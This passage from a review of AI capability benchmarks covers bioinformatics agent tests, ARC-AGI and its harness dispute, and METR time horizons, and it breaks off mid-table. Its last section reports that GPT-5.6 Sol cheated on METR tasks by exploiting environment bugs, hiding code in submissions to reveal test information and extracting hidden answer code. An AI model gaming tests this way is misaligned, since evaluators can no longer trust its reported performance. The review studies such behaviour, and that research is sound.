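The 20 tasks come from published papers and average 67 gigabytes of raw data each. The prompt gives the research question and the tools, settings and filtering rules to use. An agent has up to 24 hours to write and run code, and a separate language model blocks web requests that could reveal the original results. Across all the tasks, the agent must produce 138 files, such as a table of gene activity.

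A program then compares each file with the published version. For a table, it might score how well the rows, columns and numbers each match, then multiply the three scores. A file passes at 0.80 or above. Scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.88 multiply to 0.79, so a file can match well on all three and still fail. Koch and colleagues chose 0.80 because it was the average score of the files that experts judged to have kept the main biological meaning. Some of those files presumably scored below 0.80, so the pass mark may be slightly too strict.

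GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models, at 48%, followed by Kimi K3 at 47% and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 46% each. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it formatted some files wrongly. The models averaged 37% on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of data, but only 10% on those with more than 100. They passed 30% of results one step removed from the raw data, 44% of those two steps removed, and 24% of those at least three steps removed. Koch and colleagues conclude that models can now carry out many analyses in sequence, each comparable to the single tasks that challenged models a year earlier.

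Koch and colleagues used another language model to label what went wrong in each run. Two failures to carry out the work, stopping too early and repeating a failed attempt, were about twice as common in the worst runs as in runs overall. The benchmark couldn't show much about how well agents choose an analysis, because Koch and colleagues specified the methods in the prompt. They did so because an agent that used a valid alternative might produce different numbers and lose marks unfairly.

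### When the agent chooses the method

Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *scBench-Long* by marking only the final conclusion. Their data come from five studies on subjects such as skin cancer, lung tumours and fatal COVID-19, and are mostly of the same kind as the blood-cell table. The agent receives raw or nearly raw data and one of 21 questions, but no instructions for the analysis. It has to answer from a fixed vocabulary so that a program can mark the answer. Diks and colleagues kept a question only if they could reproduce its answer from the data.

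The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, attempted each of the 21 questions three times and passed 16 of the 63 runs, or 25%. It answered eight questions correctly at least once, but only two all three times. All the agents together passed 12% of runs. The harness made some difference, since GPT-5.4 passed six runs in one harness and two in another.

Diks and colleagues found that the recurring problems "were not simple tool-use failures". Agents often identified the relevant cells and then drew the wrong conclusion:

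- In the skin-cancer data, agents looked for the T cells that were reacting to the tumour. They tended to choose cells with genes that the literature associates with such a reaction. The question required them to combine evidence about which cells had physically attached to others with evidence about which had multiplied.
- In another task, the researchers swapped two labels, one for single cells and one for cells from tumour clusters, and left the measurements alone. They wanted to see whether agents would check the labels against the data. Many agents changed the result back to the biology they expected, or followed the data part of the way and then overgeneralised.
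- When asked whether one family of chemical signals dominated between human and monkey cells in an embryo, agents often named the family with the largest raw count. No family clearly dominated, and only two of 50 runs passed.
- No agent passed a question about tumour cells found attached to T cells. Genes linked to an immune response were more active in these tumour cells, which might have caused the contact, resulted from it, or reflected stray RNA from the T cell. Agents treated the association as evidence of a cause.

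These are mostly failures of interpretation, like the mistakes an analyst can make when naming groups of blood cells. They also show that subject knowledge, which Hennig considers necessary for sensible clustering, can mislead an agent that relies on it more than on the measurements.

The pass rates probably understate how well the agents would do in ordinary work. Diks and colleagues included wrong answers designed to catch common shortcuts, and they examined earlier attempts by several models while making the questions harder. They acknowledge that the marking can reject a valid answer they did not foresee. They give no scores for human analysts under the same conditions, so we can't tell from the results whether people would do better.

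Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46% on a benchmark whose prompts supplied the method and 25% on one whose prompts didn't. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for the gap to measure how hard it is to choose a method. A fairer comparison would use the same material and vary how much of the work is already done for the model.

### How much structure a model needs to describe clusters

*How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind on groups of scientific papers. It started from 100 published reviews that each divided a research field into clusters and described them. The typical field had about 500 papers and five clusters.

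The reviews linked papers by the references they share. If one paper cites works A, B, C and D and another cites B, D and E, the link between them has a strength of 2. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez rebuilt each collection and ran the Louvain algorithm on these links. They then asked a language model to describe the clusters, giving it different amounts of help. A program checked each set of descriptions by assigning every paper to the description closest to it in meaning and comparing the resulting groups with the Louvain clusters.

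| What the model received | Agreement with the algorithm's clusters | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| The search query only | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| The query and all titles and abstracts | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| The papers already sorted into clusters | 0.18 | 0.040 |
| The ten most strongly linked papers from each cluster | 0.16 | 0.038 |
| Nothing (descriptions written by people) | 0.05 | 0.026 |

The agreement column gives the median adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groupings. Asking the model to select representative papers before writing made little difference to agreement when it had to form its own clusters, and slightly lowered agreement when it was given clusters.

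Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that language models are unreliable at finding the structure of a field from scratch and work best when an algorithm defines the clusters for them to interpret. The agreement scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they measure agreement with the algorithm's clusters, and the models that scored best had received those clusters in advance. The models that had to form their own clusters received titles and abstracts but not reference lists, so they could not count shared references.

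The silhouette score gives a fairer comparison because it depends on the content of the abstracts, not on the answer key. By this measure, a model that formed its own clusters from the abstracts did as well as one that was given clusters. All the silhouette scores are close to zero, however, so none of the groupings was distinct. The human descriptions scored lowest in both columns, but this is weak evidence about their quality because they were written for readers, not to reproduce an algorithm's output.

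Every model's descriptions were close in meaning to the human ones, even when the model was given no papers. A convincing description of a cluster is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the cluster in the data.

An agent with access to the references could run the Louvain algorithm itself, so it might not need anyone to prepare the clusters. It would still have to decide that shared references were the right measure of similarity, and this experiment did not test whether it could. In every version, people also supplied the number of clusters.

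### The enzyme system and who framed the problem

In all of these tests, people had already found the answer. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, claims that its model has found something previously unknown. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) describes Claude searching DNA data with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The comparison is with CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Its DNA contains a short sequence that repeats at regular intervals. Press accounts based on Anthropic's announcement, including Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, and Exame's *Claude descobre ferramenta inédita para modificar o DNA* (2026), describe the work as follows:

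1. Scientists told Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised.
2. About 950 agents collected more than 200,000 sequences, picked out some 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. This took 21 hours.
3. During the search, one agent noticed a regular pattern of repeats in the DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes.
4. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. It then wrote a report for the scientists.
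5. People carried out the laboratory experiments.

Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene and the row of repeats, and it occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so the claim to novelty depends on the repeats and the neighbouring gene. Nobody knows what the system does. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* adds that Anthropic has not yet shown that the enzyme is active. The company released the results before peer review, although Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read them at its request and called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

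A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that Claude had made the discovery alone. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago from the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

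Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those conversations. The first statement is compatible with Mestre's account, because a group can study something for four years without publishing it. His group may therefore have found the system first, even if Claude found it independently.

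Whether Claude did find it independently depends mainly on its training data, which outsiders can't easily check. Exame reports that Anthropic ran the search ten more times with the same prompt, and that the agents never examined the relevant stretch of DNA. If Claude had learned from Mestre's drafts that these enzymes were important, we might expect at least some of those searches to examine it. But this is weak evidence that Claude found it independently, because a model might recall such a draft only after reading the right sequence.

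People had narrowed the problem considerably before Claude began. They chose the family of enzymes, and had good reason to expect discoveries there because biologists had already found useful tools among such systems. According to SMARTmania, the prompt also included an instruction to look for unknown partner genes beside the enzyme. This fits Roitblat's view that people do much of the work of turning a vague problem into a well-structured one.

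But the prompt did not mention repeats. If Claude was not drawing on Mestre's drafts, an agent picked out a feature that nobody had told it to look for, measured it in a sensible way and checked whether it was new. The choice test covers these kinds of decision, and the agent made them using raw DNA sequences rather than a prepared table of features. The process was unreliable, and in the ten failed searches the agents went wrong at an earlier step, deciding which part of the data to examine. This step is close to what Voss meant when he wrote that an AGI would have to control its own intake of data.

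## ARC-AGI: learning the rules of unfamiliar puzzles and games

Subject knowledge can help or mislead an agent working on real data, which makes its results hard to interpret. Such knowledge matters much less in the ARC-AGI benchmarks, where each task is a puzzle or game on a grid of coloured squares and the test-taker has to work out the rules from a few observations. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the first version along with a new definition of intelligence.

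### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argues that playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. A person has to learn chess, using abilities that would also let them learn other things. Developers can make a program as skilled as they like by writing knowledge of chess into it or training it on any amount of data, so its skill is little evidence of how well it copes with anything new. In his view, skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

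Chollet uses "generalization" for the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and he distinguishes several degrees of it:

- Local generalization covers new cases of a known task, after training on many similar cases. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs has it.
- Broad generalization covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee, without further human help. A robot that could enter any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would have it.
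- Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, had it.

The Llama models that improved at grouping points after practising on 100,000 similar lists showed local generalization. Chollet also considers what the developers knew. If a programmer studies a type of puzzle and writes a rule for solving it, the program can solve new puzzles of that type, but the programmer did the generalizing. His stricter standard, "developer-aware generalization", requires the situation to be new to both the system and its developers. Voss also worried about crediting software with intelligence that belongs to the human.

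Chollet's formal definition comes from algorithmic information theory, the field that also supplied the Kolmogorov complexity in Legg and Hutter's formula. It has four main terms:

- Scope is the range of tasks under consideration.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the tasks go beyond what the system has already met.
- Priors are what the system knows before it starts learning.
- Experience is what it takes in while learning.

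Intelligence is then how efficiently a system acquires skill across the scope. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after five million. A test of skill would rank them equally, but by Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent.

Measuring the priors and experience of a model trained on much of the internet would be very hard. ARC-AGI avoids this problem by using tasks that need very little prior knowledge and should be new to every test-taker.

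### Puzzles with a few examples

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of separate puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic notions that everybody has, such as that a group of touching cells can be an object.

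A small puzzle in this format might look as follows, with numbers for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
2 2 . .     2 2 . .     2 . . .     . . . .     3 . . .
2 . . .  →  2 . . .     . . 1 1  →  . . 1 1     3 . . 2  →  ?
. . . 1     . . . .     . . 1 1     . . 1 1     3 . . 2
. . . 1     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
```

After the first example, the rule could be to keep colour 2, to keep the shape in the top left corner, or to keep the larger shape. The second example rules out the first two, because a shape of colour 2 in the top left corner disappears. The answer to the test therefore keeps the three cells of colour 3, even though that colour appears in neither example. Stranger rules would also fit both examples, so the solver needs a preference for simple rules, as with the series 2, 4, 6, 8.

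Colour, position and size are features, and nobody tells the solver which one matters. The puzzle therefore covers part of the choice test, with two observations instead of thousands. But the puzzle's designer chose examples that show which feature matters, and real data often doesn't show this.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and an annual competition. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the later improvement to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. Language models that answer immediately did badly on the puzzles and still do.

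ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles than ARC-AGI-1, and people take about 300 seconds on average to solve one instead of 30. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, using a small model trained on artificial puzzles. By July 2026, general-purpose models scored far higher. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the commentator Alberto, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also scored over 90% on both. Competition entries have to run on limited computing power, so the rise from 24% to 90% is partly due to the general-purpose models using more of it.

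Some of it may also come from practice on large numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation keeps its test puzzles secret, but they resemble the public ones, so a developer can make more of the same kind. A model can generate millions of new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. A secret puzzle is then likely to resemble one the model has practised on, so the model needs only local generalization to solve it.

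The foundation believes this has happened, whether deliberately or not. Its evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

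### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but includes no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning. Players have to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

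In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine the rules learned earlier. The designers used only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and creatures with goals, and ruled out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

They also tried to make every game new. To check this, they asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. To guard against luck, they rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for some tutorial levels.

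The 110 hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Practising on the public games should therefore help less, which addresses the weakness of the earlier versions.

### Scoring by the number of actions

A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level,

S = (h / a)², with h / a capped at 1.15

- h is the human baseline, the number of actions taken by a middling player among those who completed the level.
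- a is the number of actions the system took.

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that never completes it scores 0. The foundation says a level score can reach 115%, although the formula as printed would allow 132%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels,

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so its maximum is 100%. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

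For example, a system might complete the first three of five levels, taking as many actions as the baseline on the first, twice as many on the second and 1.25 times as many on the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.64, so its game score is (1 + 0.5 + 1.92) / 15, or 23%. The official tests stop a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. A system that finishes just before this limit scores about 4% on that level.

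Even a player who completed every level would therefore score only 44% if they took 1.5 times the baseline number of actions. The scoring is meant to expose systems that win by trying everything. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and then searched widely for a winning combination. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

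The 100% often quoted as the human score on ARC-AGI-3 is the share of games that some people, though not everyone, can solve on a first attempt, rather than an average score. The foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but 48% is more plausible than Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90%, because the scoring formula heavily penalises extra actions.

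The baseline has also become less demanding since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original baseline as the second-best of ten players. Both versions leave out players who gave up on a level, so on the hardest levels h comes from people good enough to reach and finish them.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that under this formula, exploratory actions lower the score quadratically, while internal computation doesn't affect it. A model can therefore deliberate for any length of time before it presses a key. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game, and their $5 bonus depended on finishing it, not on using few actions.

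### From under 1% to 62.7% in six months

The four leading models tested at launch all scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% after the foundation recalculated the results with the new baseline. The table gives later official scores on hidden games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March 2026 release) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
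| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra kept compact notes on each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. Some testers also used a harness that let it write and run code. In the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and then for the patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on screen.

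*Transforming Integer Grids* argues that earlier models were held back more by perception than by planning. People see a picture, but the models receive 4,096 numbers and have to recover the shapes from them. The foundation had rejected this explanation in its paper because Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with a specially built harness and the same input format. However, one game is weak evidence, and a harness that runs code could have helped the model find shapes as well as choose a strategy.

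### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published both the score of 62.7% and a score of 99.9% that the same model achieved on the same games with a different harness.

The dispute over harnesses had begun in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and its own brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 frames of 4,096 cells each.

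OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from turn to turn and its older history was summarised ("compaction") instead of deleted. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these are the same two features as in OpenAI's experiment.

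| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different levels of effort, but the gap is large at every level.

One reading is that 62.7% measures the model and the rest of Astra's 99.9% comes from the software around it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the bottom row of the table. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's preferred setup than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Only the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with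 GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the harness without the memory features, where Astra scored 62.7%.

The other reading is that 99.9% measures the model as people use it, while the Standard harness handicaps it. Chollet leaned this way in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He conceded that different settings make companies' results harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

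His distinction matters because a harness made for particular games can contain most of the solution. The foundation has released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Another harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. These harnesses supply the skill for particular games, whereas a memory feature contains no information about any game. Such a feature is also not enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3% on the easier public games.

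The higher score therefore seems the better measure of whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, because we would not test a person by erasing their thoughts after every move. The lower score still reveals a weakness, since Astra lost information it needed later when it had to choose what to write down. An agent on a long project could have the same trouble. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the memory features a capability contortion.

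In the Provider Adapter results, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model generally needs about as few actions as people do.

This is efficiency in Chollet's sense of learning from little experience, at least within a game. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

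### Practice on similar games

Learning the games from so little experience looks less impressive if Astra had already practised on thousands of similar ones. Chollet's definition also counts experience from before the test, and the format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since a preview in 2025.

Critics raised this concern about Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test format became known and could have trained it on similar puzzles, rewarding it for exploring, discovering rules and correcting its mistakes. Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and there is no evidence that it used the actual test games. ARC Prize attributes the higher score to better logical reasoning.

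Some evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two other leading models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests it recognised the type of game. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers these results consistent with training on a particular genre, though he cannot tell from the test what Anthropic's training data contained.

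The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out almost six months after the benchmark. ARC Prize can refuse to test a harness that contains game strategies, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The secret games limit how far practice helps, since they differ from the public ones and from one another. If Astra practised on similar games, its score would still show that it can learn the rules of many different games in a familiar genre, which is closer to broad than to local generalization. The score would not show extreme generalization or meet Chollet's standard that the situation be new to the developers.

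### How the games differ from real data

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to the choice test of all the cases so far. If each cell of the grid is a feature, a frame is an item with 4,096 unlabeled features. Most of the cells vary together because they belong to the same few objects, much as a robin's mass varies with its volume. To win, a player has to find those objects, work out which of their properties matter and discover what they are for. Astra did this in dozens of games that people had not explained to it. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can find structure only when people supply the framing.

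The games provide narrower evidence than their number of features suggests, because the designers made sure each game had a clear structure to find. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic rules and fixed goals, and that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In Roitblat's terms, each game is a well-structured problem, and the player only has to discover the structure.

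Determinism makes it much easier to learn from a few observations. If pressing a key always has the same effect in the same situation, one contrary result disproves a rule. But if one observation in ten is wrong at random, a player who starts out undecided between a rule and its opposite should still give the rule a 10% chance of being correct after one contrary result. Three in a row reduce that chance to about 0.1%. Measurements such as the blood-cell data contain many such errors, whereas the games display every coloured square correctly.

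ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games, like real-world tasks, require agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt. Even if real work requires these abilities, they may not be enough for it. Games without noise or subject matter give agents little opportunity to misinterpret data in the ways they misinterpreted biological data.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and 55 games cover a small part of that range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* makes the more limited claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes, there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and several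 proposed tests, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, require a body.

Players of the games can also see when they have understood a level well enough to finish it, because the next level appears. Most datasets lack such a signal. Someone who divides patients or customers into groups may never find out that another grouping would have served the purpose better.

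## METR's time horizons: how long a task AI can complete

The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 had about 20 minutes for each game, but much skilled work takes days or weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how well models handle longer work. For each model it reports a time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Length means the time a skilled person needs, and the model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

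### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task.
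3. It gives the model tools, such as the ability to run code, and has it attempt each task six times.
4. Reviewers look at suspicious runs, and METR normally counts cheating as failure.
5. METR fits a curve of success against human time and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, this is a logistic curve based on the logarithm of human time. We can write it as

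p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

- p is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.
- b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original set of tasks (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points fix b at about 0.81. The curve predicts that GPT-5 will complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. If we extend the curve to 99% success, the horizon is only about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

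On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate across tasks therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each one. Something other than length makes many of these tasks easy or hard for GPT-5.

The 80% horizon is also less informative than it looks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and the 50% and 80% horizons are therefore not fully independent. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, which reduces the predicted success on shorter tasks even if the model does them as well as before.

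### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

The table shows 50% horizons for some leading models, with 95% confidence intervals. All but the last two rows come from an update that METR (2026) published in January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
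| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

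GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes here instead of 137 because METR changed the tasks. The January update enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and revised or removed some existing ones. This raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered the original GPT-4's by 35%. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for the newer models are therefore somewhat too high.

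The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can't find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half without enough tasks that the model fails.

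Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects METR's time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as we would expect if such errors multiply every model's horizon by a similar amount. An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the doubling time more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, for instance, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and therefore how fast AI has recently improved.

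METR estimates that AI's time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The last figure was 109 days with the old tasks, so the apparent acceleration depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

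### Extending the trend to 160 hours

If the trend continues, the time horizon will grow tenfold, from 16 hours to 160, which is about a month of full-time work. That takes 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 160 hours | Date reached, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 13 months | April 2027 |
| 196 days | 21 months | December 2027 |

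The count starts in March 2026 because METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview that month. The four-month rate is Newsroom America's figure for METR's earlier chart.

The calculation assumes that the horizon in March was 16 hours. If it was actually eight hours, every date is one doubling time later, and if it was 32 hours, every date is one doubling time earlier.

It also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off can look exponential early on, and METR notes that small differences in the data would then lead to very different estimates of the level at which growth stops.

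A less obvious assumption is that making a task ten times longer always makes it harder by the same amount. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by recalculating the horizons of 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Lengthening an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

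This casts doubt on the early part of the trend, when models were crossing the easy stretch, but it doesn't explain the recent growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch at 60 minutes, and less than a year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, a doubling every 97 days. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 alone would allow a doubling time anywhere from 57 to 149 days. METR's 228 tasks contain too little evidence to settle whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate between 16 and 160 hours.

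### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

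| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
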